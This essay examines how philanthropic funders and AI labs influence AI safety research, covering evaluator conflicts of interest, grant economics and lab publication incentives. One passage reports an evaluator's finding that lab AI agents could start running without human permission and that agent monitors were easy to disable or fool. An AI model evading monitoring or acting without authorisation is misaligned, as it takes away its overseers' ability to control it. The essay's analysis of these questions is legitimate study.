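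Even that amount would probably not be most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The tax filing shows $10.1 billion in total assets. If that total excludes the Anthropic shares, adding $7.7 billion would make Anthropic about 43% of the portfolio. If it includes them at the $500 million that Forbes estimated in 2025, Anthropic would now make up about 45%. Either share is still a very large investment in one company, so Bass's main worry about the donor does not depend on Anthropic being most of the portfolio.

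The connection between Good Ventures and METR is weaker. METR names many but not all of its donors. The list includes Pew, Packard and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's job advertisement said the foundation had funded almost all of the five groups the earlier commenter had named, and METR was one of the five. Open Philanthropy also supported the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR's team was still part of it.

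METR has clearer links to other early investors in Anthropic. Its list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. The list does not show whether either man still owns shares, or how much of METR's budget their money provides.

Bass's "payroll" claim is wrong on the available evidence. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though those companies give it substantial free use of their models. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

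Bass also argued that the same donors pay journalists to spread alarm about AI, and that this creates more demand for METR. Coefficient Giving has made two direct grants totalling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors do not control its reporting. The funding does not show that the reporting is false or that anyone designed the arrangement to help Anthropic.

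### Personal gain

A favourable evaluation makes people who own Anthropic shares richer. Moskovitz and Tuna largely removed this conflict of interest for themselves by giving away their shares. Anthropic's founders still have it, because a founder who owns 1.8% of the company and gives away 80% of that stake would keep about $3.5 billion at the May valuation.

For METR's staff, the obvious risks are owning shares in the lab they evaluate and hoping for a job there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but a ban on equity does not address job offers. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) found that AEF-1, a proposed standard for independent evaluators, did not cover recent employment or pending job offers and let an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI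 companies.

### Financial dependence

An evaluator whose staff own no shares in an AI lab may still need money from someone who does. Suppose a critical report from METR reduced Anthropic's value by 1%. A nonprofit with $7.7 billion in shares would lose $77 million, more than all the commitments METR reported for six months. The nonprofit would have a financial reason to prefer a gentler report, though it wouldn't necessarily punish METR for a critical one. Selling the shares and investing in other things could greatly reduce this conflict.

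METR guards against conflicts of interest mainly by having many donors and refusing money from the labs. Its *Why donate?* states that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

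The stricter rule matters much more now that Anthropic's employees have billions of dollars to give away. According to Transformer, Karnofsky wrote that they could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review Anthropic. METR's rule bars it from taking their money, but as worded it does not cover early investors who never worked at a lab. METR could address this gap by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether that donor holds shares in a company METR evaluates.

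METR also depends on the labs for access to their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is no real check because Anthropic can withdraw that access at any time. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, and waived its right to block their reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may tell the public that it did so. These terms make it hard for Anthropic to suppress a report unnoticed, but METR may still worry about whether Anthropic will invite it back.

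METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI which found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without human knowledge or permission. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic needed only modest effort to disable or fool its systems for monitoring agents. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An evaluator protecting Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the finding about its monitoring, though outsiders can't know whether METR softened other findings.

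### A shared outlook

People can also misjudge a lab because they think like its staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

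Staff also move between the funder and the evaluator. Ajeya Cotra, who used to make technical grants at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. She knows the field unusually well, which is a good reason to hire her. But if grantmakers, evaluators and lab researchers have all learned from the same people, they may overlook the same dangers, and neither a ban on lab money nor more donors would fix this.

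Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving's staff might also sincerely believe that her campaign won't help, and the list of grants would be the same in either case.

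## Whether grants shape what safety researchers study

A list of grants doesn't show what the researchers would have studied with other funding or none. Open Philanthropy could have provided most of the philanthropic money for AI safety and still changed the research very little, if it mainly funded work that researchers already wanted to do. It could also have changed the research a great deal without telling anyone what to work on.

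### Four ways a grant can matter

The simplest effect is selection, in which a funder changes what a field studies by picking people who already hold a research agenda it likes, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of a field's 100 researchers study whether AI systems deceive people and the other half study whether the systems treat people unfairly. If a funder supports 20 of the deception researchers and 5 of the fairness researchers, and everyone else leaves for other jobs, the share of the field studying deception rises from 50% to 80%.

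A grant can also lead researchers to switch topics. A fairness researcher might see a call for proposals on deception, decide the funding is worth the switch, and spend three years on a subject she would otherwise have ignored.

Training shapes researchers' choices more slowly. A student on a three-month fellowship learns which problems her mentors take seriously, whose papers to read and what counts as a good result. Ten years later, she may choose the topics her mentors would have chosen, without needing a grant as an incentive.

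A funder also leaves out some questions, which may go unstudied if nobody else pays for them. This effect is the hardest to detect because a study that was never done has no paper or authors to look up.

The table shows what evidence would reveal each effect.

| Effect | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Selection | Winners already worked on the funder's topics, and rejected applicants with other interests left the field |
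| Switching | Winners moved towards the funder's topics, while equally good applicants who just missed a grant did not |
| Training | People who barely got into a fellowship later chose different topics from people who barely missed it |
| Omission | Good proposals on a question failed with every funder, or researchers never wrote them because they expected to fail |

All these comparisons need information about people who did not receive grants. Open Philanthropy's public records list only recipients, so outsiders have never been able to make them for AI safety. Economists have made some of these comparisons for medical research.

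### The price of a new direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, usually lets scientists propose their own ideas. Sometimes it instead asks for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2–3 million for them. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes what happened to the scientists who applied.

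Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. For example, two proposals might get the same score from reviewers, but one goes to an institute with money to spare and the other to an institute that has nearly run out. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners might have been better scientists or already working on the topic.

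Scientists who won the NIH grants published more than applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. The grants therefore changed what these scientists studied, but both differences faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction, based on which scientists applied, how much money was available and how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to the call. To measure similarity, he used software that compares the subjects two documents share and gives more weight to rare ones. All else equal, a shared subject that appears in 1 in 10,000 documents counts 100 times as much as one that appears in 1 in 100.

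Scientists mostly applied for grants on topics already close to their own work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted applicants, but it mattered far less than similarity.

Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation would require four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies the usual funding was about $333,000 a year.

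One standard deviation is not a large change. In an appendix to the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. He picks three possible next projects, each a standard deviation apart in similarity, that a virologist could do without leaving the field: a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

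The estimated price may be too high or too low for an ordinary topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these calls for proposals to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have avoided those subjects for good reasons, which would make the estimate too high. Congress also requests some topics after lobbying by patients' groups, and the diseases they lobby for tend to offer better scientific opportunities, which would make it too low.

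*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) reports in its abstract that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

### What scientists do with more freedom

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques that came out of it.

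*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story to show how much the terms of a grant can matter. Capecchi was free to ignore the advice, but he believed the NIH would have cut him off if he had failed. A more cautious scientist would probably have done what the reviewers wanted without being ordered to.

The three economists studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to see what happens when scientists don't face this threat. The institute funds "people, not projects", usually for five years at a time, and lets its scientists change course. A scientist who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while looking for another funder. NIH grants typically last three to five years and pay for a specific project, and NIH is much less forgiving of failure when it decides whether to renew them.

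The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, most of whom depended on the NIH. They dropped people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 institute scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners whose records were similar to those of the institute scientists, and measured how each group's output changed over time.

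The institute's appointments raised the number of papers its scientists published by 39% and nearly doubled the number that ranked in the most-cited 1%. The scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their research subjects changed more than the comparison group's, with about 10% less overlap between earlier and later papers.

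The institute did not assign these appointments at random, and it may be good at spotting scientists who were about to try something new, though that does not easily explain why they also failed more often. It also gave them more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists. The findings on research direction are harder to explain by money alone, so they are reasonably good evidence that freedom leads scientists to explore.

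The extra output began to appear only four to five years after the appointment, about when the effects of the NIH's targeted grants had faded. A funder who judged a flexible grant after two years would therefore miss most of its benefit. But AI safety funders who think transformative AI may be close have less reason to wait five years for a result.

### How far this applies to AI safety

Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, roughly a sixteenth of the $4 million that Myers estimated a 30% change would require. If safety researchers were like biomedical scientists, most of these grants would have been far too small to change what an established researcher studies very much.

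There are two reasons to expect safety grants to influence research topics more than biomedical grants do. First, an AI researcher can usually switch to a new problem by renting computing power and reusing the same programming skills, whereas a single piece of equipment for a biology lab often costs more than $100,000. Second, a safety nonprofit may depend on one foundation for most of its budget, while a biomedical scientist whom the NIH turns down for one topic can apply again with another idea.

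Many recipients of safety funding were also early in their careers. Someone choosing a first research topic has no old one to give up, so the switching cost that Myers measured does not apply. Training newcomers is therefore a much cheaper way to influence a field than persuading professors to switch topics, and it fits Karnofsky's 2016 aim of bringing in more people.

In most of the cases with enough detail to check, funders seem to have supported research that people already wanted to do, rather than changing what they studied. Examples include the general support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the eight 2015 grants for work that would probably have happened anyway. These cases come from the first years, when almost everyone in the field already had strong views about AI risk, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of people who joined later.

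### Thirty-seven times too much attention

If grants determined what researchers studied, the best-funded topics should usually attract the most research. A dataset from July 2026 allows a rough test. It sorts 323 events between 2005 and June 2026 into 18 research directions. The events include grants, important papers and the founding of organisations. The dataset's compiler also counted preprints on each topic by searching for keywords.

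Interpretability looks like an exception. The dataset contains only $1.04 million in itemised grants for it (grants with a known amount, recipient and year), but it had about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from that sum at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

The $1.04 million figure is almost certainly far too low. If it were accurate, it would suggest that philanthropy had almost nothing to do with the growth of interpretability.

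The dataset's itemised grants come from just 79 entries, some of which combine a funder's giving for a whole year. Coefficient Giving had 226 public AI safety grants in 2025 alone. The dataset includes $177 million in itemised grants from the foundation over its whole history, less than half of the roughly $400 million reported in the funder bulletin for 2025. It lists no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $325,000 to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team in 2023.

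The way the compiler classified the grants makes the problem worse. Field-building is the largest category, at $326 million, and it seems to include a lot of general support and money for training programmes, some of which pays for interpretability. For example, the dataset's paper counts include work like the MATS project that steered GPT-2 with "Love" and "Hate" under interpretability, but the money for MATS would probably count as field-building.

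Interpretability would need about $38 million (37 × $1.04 million) to match the average number of papers per dollar. Moving $37 million, or about 11% of the field-building category, to interpretability would close the gap. Some field-building money paid for government institutes, so the true share might have to be higher, but fellowships and general support could plausibly have paid for that much interpretability research.

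The figure also excludes investments. Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally, raised $50 million from investors, about 48 times the interpretability grants in the dataset. If the calculation included this and the other $218 million or so that investors put into safety start-ups, interpretability would have about as many papers as expected from its funding. This is not a better measure, because investors want products more than papers, but it shows that the factor of 37 depends almost entirely on which money the compiler counted.

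Even that calculation leaves out spending by the labs, which paid for much of the most influential work. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic has studied language models since 2021, but the dataset omits its salary and computing costs because Anthropic does not publish them. The number of papers is also uncertain. The search term "interpretability" brought in papers from all over machine learning, and removing it cut the count to a fraction of what it had been.

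Even a perfect count of papers and dollars could not show whether grants changed anyone's research. A topic might have many papers and little grant money because researchers like it, because companies pay for it or because it is cheap to study. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had no itemised grants in the dataset, but papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Companies needed the technique for their products, so researchers had plenty of reason to study it without foundation grants.

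Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas in its 2025 call for proposals. Counting papers in those areas before and after the call, and in similar areas it left out, would help show whether the grants changed what researchers studied. If the named areas grew faster than the others only after the call, the money probably had some effect, though the foundation might also have picked areas that were about to grow anyway.

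### How newcomers learn what matters

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues studied how people come to share an outlook on AI safety. They begin with an imaginary student who wants to work on the ethics of technology. She joins a student group that reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, chooses a career in which she hopes to do the most good, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads papers that people share on the same forums.

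Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that sustain the AI safety community. Forums and career advice bring people in and help them decide what to do next, while forecasts of AI progress make some problems seem more urgent than others. Research papers turn those concerns into technical questions, and prize competitions encourage outsiders to work on them. Donors who share the community's concerns, including the FTX Future Fund before it collapsed, have funded these activities.

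This is a convincing description of how training could shape researchers' views, but it can't show how strong the effect is. The student in the story wanted to reduce harm from technology before she opened *Superintelligence*, and the forums may have attracted people who already found such arguments persuasive. To tell whether the group changed its members' views, someone would have to follow similar students who never joined. Every academic field also has its own reading lists, conferences and prizes, so these don't by themselves make a field unusually closed.

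MATS could provide a much better test. Applications to the programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Many applicants must therefore just miss a place. MATS could estimate how much the programme changes its fellows' interests by comparing what these applicants and those who barely got in are studying three years later. Its figure for how many alumni work in AI safety doesn't measure this, since many might have found safety jobs without MATS.

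Transformer also reports some evidence that demand from students can lead established researchers to change topics. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the number of people looking for advisers had pushed some academics who study language towards mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computations in detail. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they wrote.

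If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, a funder can influence a professor without giving the professor a grant. The funder pays for a fellowship, the fellowship interests students in a topic, and the professor takes up the topic to attract those students. A record of grants would show only the fellowship. But Saphra and Wiegreffe were describing their own part of the field rather than counting people who switched, and some of these academics may have mostly given a new name to similar work.

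Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety blames funders more directly. He called the surge in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The dataset is missing the kind of funding he describes. If it were complete, its figure of $1.04 million would be strong evidence against his claim.

Interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while a separate search for all safety papers found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability was therefore equivalent to about 20% of the total in 2021 and 17% in 2025. These shares are rough because the two searches used different keywords, but they suggest that interpretability grew along with the rest of the field rather than displacing other safety research. Grantmakers may still have kept the share from falling further.

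### Safety and ethics

Critics of AI safety often argue that attention to distant catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the term "AI safety" should cover any research meant to reduce harm from AI. In practice, many people treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to the field or outside it.

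Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians invite. A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on "AI safety" and focuses on catastrophes may therefore reinforce the idea that safety means preventing them, even if it never objects to other research. But researchers drew much the same boundary before the foundation had spent much, so its money can't be the only cause.

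Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check whether the matching papers belonged. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

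Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers together and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The separation is less extreme than it may sound, because about half of all collaborations would be within a group even if two equally large groups chose their partners at random. But it is unlikely to be due to chance. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random many times, they very rarely got as much separation.

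About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 90.7%. If a few of the people who work on both subjects changed jobs, the two communities might have much less contact.

However, 51% of the authors in the network, which includes only people with at least two papers, had published work that matched keywords from both lists. This suggests that many researchers work on both sets of topics even if they don't often write with people on the other side. Keywords are also a crude guide to what someone believes. A paper on protecting image classifiers from attack could count as safety even if its authors have never thought about superintelligence.

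The study left out preprints and forum posts, where the most tightly connected safety researchers often publish, so it may underestimate how separate that group is. It also did not compare this divide with those between other specialities, such as computer vision and robotics, so it is hard to know whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

Most importantly for the critics' argument, Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration rather than funding. The nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers do not suggest that safety has crowded out ethics at these 12 conferences, although three of the conferences specialise in safety or ethics, which may affect the balance. Ethics also has its own funders, including the Ford Foundation's partners in Humanity AI. To show that safety grants left ethics questions unstudied, someone would need to find good proposals that no funder would support.

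### The charge of insularity

Social ties like the ones METR has disclosed are common across the field. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors with links to effective altruism funds many of the training programmes and nonprofits, and that researchers' friends and partners often work in the same offices or at the labs.

Some safety researchers also have little contact with outside reviewers. David Krueger, a machine learning professor formerly at Cambridge, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary conferences. One typical answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, considers far too slow for work on the latest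 models.

Many researchers post their results on the forum LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum instead. They get detailed comments within days, but mostly from people who share their assumptions. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and having a job in alignment is not enough. This may keep the quality of discussion high, but it also lets the community decide who can take part.

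Research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, shows how this could go wrong. A group of critics compared it with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when researchers who badly wanted the animals to talk read too much into their signs. The critics noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics still thought the risk was serious, and wanted more careful experiments for that reason.

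This objection concerns how researchers interpret their results more than how they choose their topics. Outsiders could test it by repeating the experiments, which makes it more useful than a general complaint about groupthink. The problem it describes is also hard to attribute to grants in particular, since the labs pay for some of this research and have their own reasons to influence what their staff publish.

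Shared funders and friendships do not keep everyone on the same topic. For example, Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, still published its criticism of the community.

### The foundation's reply

Berger and Oehlsen answer the charge by pointing to grantees who disagree with the foundation and with each other. They write that the foundation gave grantees a lot of flexibility in the early years because it was so uncertain about what would help. It therefore ended up funding people with conflicting views about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which it considered a strength.

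Their best example is a pair of studies on biological weapons discussed in the same 2024 *Politico* article. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, by the think tank RAND, found that the models then available did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The foundation had funded both groups. The studies examined somewhat different conditions, so both could be right, but they had opposite implications for policy.

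This is good evidence that a group could reach a reassuring conclusion and still get the foundation's money, but weaker evidence that the foundation doesn't influence what people study. Both groups were studying whether AI makes biological attacks easier, a question the foundation already considered important. A funder can be open to any answer and still be the main reason so many people are working on the question.

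The foundation also held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. It gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, for a paper that strongly challenged the foundation's thinking at the time. Few funders pay people to argue against them, and publicly rewarding a critic shows other researchers that disagreement won't necessarily cost them money.

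Prizes are also among the activities that Ahmed and colleagues identified as holding the community together. The contest rewarded people for engaging with the foundation's own views on AI risk. To enter, even critics who thought AI risk was a distraction from more important problems had to write about the questions the foundation had chosen.

Berger and Oehlsen picked these examples themselves, and a foundation that makes hundreds of grants could find a few dissenters even if it usually avoided funding them. A better test would be whether grantees who publish results the foundation dislikes get their grants renewed as often as similar grantees who publish results it likes. If they do, researchers have little reason to tailor their conclusions. The foundation has the records to check this and could have an outside economist do so without revealing anyone's application.

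## Whether the labs shape the safety research they pay for

A foundation influences researchers mainly by offering them money, which they can turn down. A lab pays its researchers' salaries, owns the models and chips they need, and decides whether they can publish their papers, so it can greatly affect what they study without telling them what to find.

### Steering without orders

A lab that hires people who already want to study interpretability will publish interpretability papers. Chris Olah had studied circuits at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, where he continued that research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted safety papers from three labs and found that Anthropic had produced roughly two-thirds of those on mechanistic interpretability. They thought the company's values and history might explain this better than commercial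 pressure. But Olah also chose Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much the company influenced his research and how much he influenced the company's.

Firing people can also change what a lab studies. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, accusing them of leaks, which they deny. They had been urging the company to keep its models' reasoning readable.

A lab can still choose between projects after it has hired the staff, because it controls their computing power. A manager can stop an experiment by denying it chips, without saying it is a bad idea. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly could not carry out its more ambitious ideas because it had too few chips.

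Product deadlines favour research that will be ready in time for the next model. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that faster releases were making safety work harder to coordinate. This is evidence of pressure on the safety staff, but it doesn't show that they gave up any line of research.

Outsiders see only the research that a lab agrees to publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. They cited a press report that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. Microsoft and three of the six universities they studied also published fewer papers, so a change of policy at DeepMind may explain only part of its drop.

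Lennart Finke gives a more direct but secondhand account in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*. He writes that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to find it harder than before to get resources or permission to publish. Labs can have good reasons to refuse permission. A paper on defending a model might help attackers, and a method that makes models both safer and more capable might help competitors. But outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result was dangerous or just embarrassing to the lab.

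Researchers paid in shares have a personal stake in the company's reputation. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $50,000 if a damaging paper reduced the company's value by 1%. The best-known case is OpenAI's old exit agreements, which put former employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company. The agreements could have discouraged former employees from speaking out, which is different from changing the results of a study.

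### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues looked for technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there, as long as the research could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 and put each in one category.

A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, and found 2,328 safety papers. It gives a rough idea of how the labs' interests differ from everyone else's, though it does not break down each lab's papers by topic.

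| Topic | Three labs, 2022–2024 | Conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and attacks on models | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the problem. Multi-agent safety concerns harm from interactions between AI systems, and control means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Some category definitions differ between the two counts, and some lab papers appear in both, so only the large differences are informative.

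The labs published relatively more on human feedback, which makes products more helpful, and on testing for dangerous abilities, which their own safety policies and some regulators require. Commercial incentives could explain both differences. But research on control and model organisms was almost absent from the conferences too, so the labs' incentives can't fully explain its neglect. The conference count also misses reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

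The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading because DeepMind had published relevant work on cooperation between AI systems. The search missed it for reasons such as the first author working elsewhere or the title lacking the right keywords.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected the labs to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", the search for alternatives to deep learning that are easier to prove safe. Research on model organisms can show that a company's models can learn to deceive people, which may alarm customers and encourage regulation. If an accident follows, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the problem.

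Anthropic has continued to study model organisms anyway. A commenter on Finke's post listed many articles from the company's alignment blog, including one about an open-source copy of a model organism. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. Incentives may therefore be a better guide to what an average company will study than to what a company with unusual founders will study.

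Safety by design is a clearer case for outside funding. It includes the kind of mathematics MIRI worked on, which may take many years and doesn't help a lab build its next product. The British government's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to one version of it.

Finke tried to measure what share of each lab's published research concerned safety. He had a language model judge the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that the share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. His search missed Anthropic's alignment blog, so the fall may not be real. Labs also keep most of their work on improving language models secret, which makes safety look like a larger part of their research than it is.

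### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" reports that companies increasingly study models before release, through alignment and testing, and neglect what happens once people use them. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', covered a set of high-risk subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion.

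The overall gap between 4% and 6% is small, but it varies widely by subject. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, so the table shows the number of papers on each subject per 1,000 generative AI papers.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4.5 | 3.9 |
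| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |

Companies published much less on medicine and misinformation, but about twice as much on false statements and coding errors. The second result counts against the idea that companies avoid studying their products' faults. A simpler explanation is that they study faults that put customers off, such as invented facts, and have less reason to study faults that may help sales, such as compulsive use.

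No paper in either group covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, though families have sued the company Character.AI over alleged harm to teenagers. *Brainrot* (2026) also argues that researchers overlook addiction. It found that papers at the main conferences and large technology companies' safety initiatives had the same two leading concerns, dangerous information and discriminatory or hateful content. If universities neglect addiction too, profit can't be the only reason it is overlooked.

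The subject counts depend on keywords, some of them narrow. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract used words such as "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance", so a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors would not count. The narrow keywords make the totals too low, probably for both groups.

University researchers may also take their topics from the labs. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities', and a student choosing a subject is likely to read highly cited papers. However, papers also get cited because they are good, and company researchers can run experiments that others can't afford. The citation counts don't show how many people changed topics because of the labs' work.

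Strauss and colleagues blame a belief in existential risk as well as commercial incentives. People who think the main danger is a powerful model acting on its own will naturally study the model more than its customers. If that belief is the main cause, the same researchers would probably publish much the same work at a nonprofit. The data can't separate the two explanations, because many of the labs' safety researchers held this belief before the labs had much to sell.

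### Did RLHF mainly speed up AI?

OpenAI's early safety researchers worked on both RLHF and debate, but only RLHF became standard in commercial chatbots. Preprints on RLHF and closely related methods increased about seventyfold between 2021 and 2025. One would expect this if labs expand the safety research that helps their products.

Debate was also harder to get working. Paul Christiano, who worked on both methods, later wrote that he had expected debate and similar techniques to show interesting results on fairly small language models, but had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. RLHF therefore had both commercial and technical advantages over debate.

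Critics charged that safety researchers had helped create the product that started an AI race. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody else was more certain to develop it. He added that safety researchers were a small fraction of the people improving AI and were not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution was probably small.

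Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF might only postpone progress. Models would still have abilities that companies had not learned to use, and someone could later unlock them quickly.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

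Much of their disagreement about the $10 billion disappeared when the critic explained that it was part of a total of $200–500 billion a year, which made it an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, but he thought it would bring artificial general intelligence forward by only one or two weeks. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, mainly because money inspired by ChatGPT would go more directly towards building general AI than most investment in the field. If RLHF deserves at least half the credit, its share would be at least 4–8 weeks. Both sides were guessing. The critic was more worried about additional companies joining the race than about the weeks themselves.

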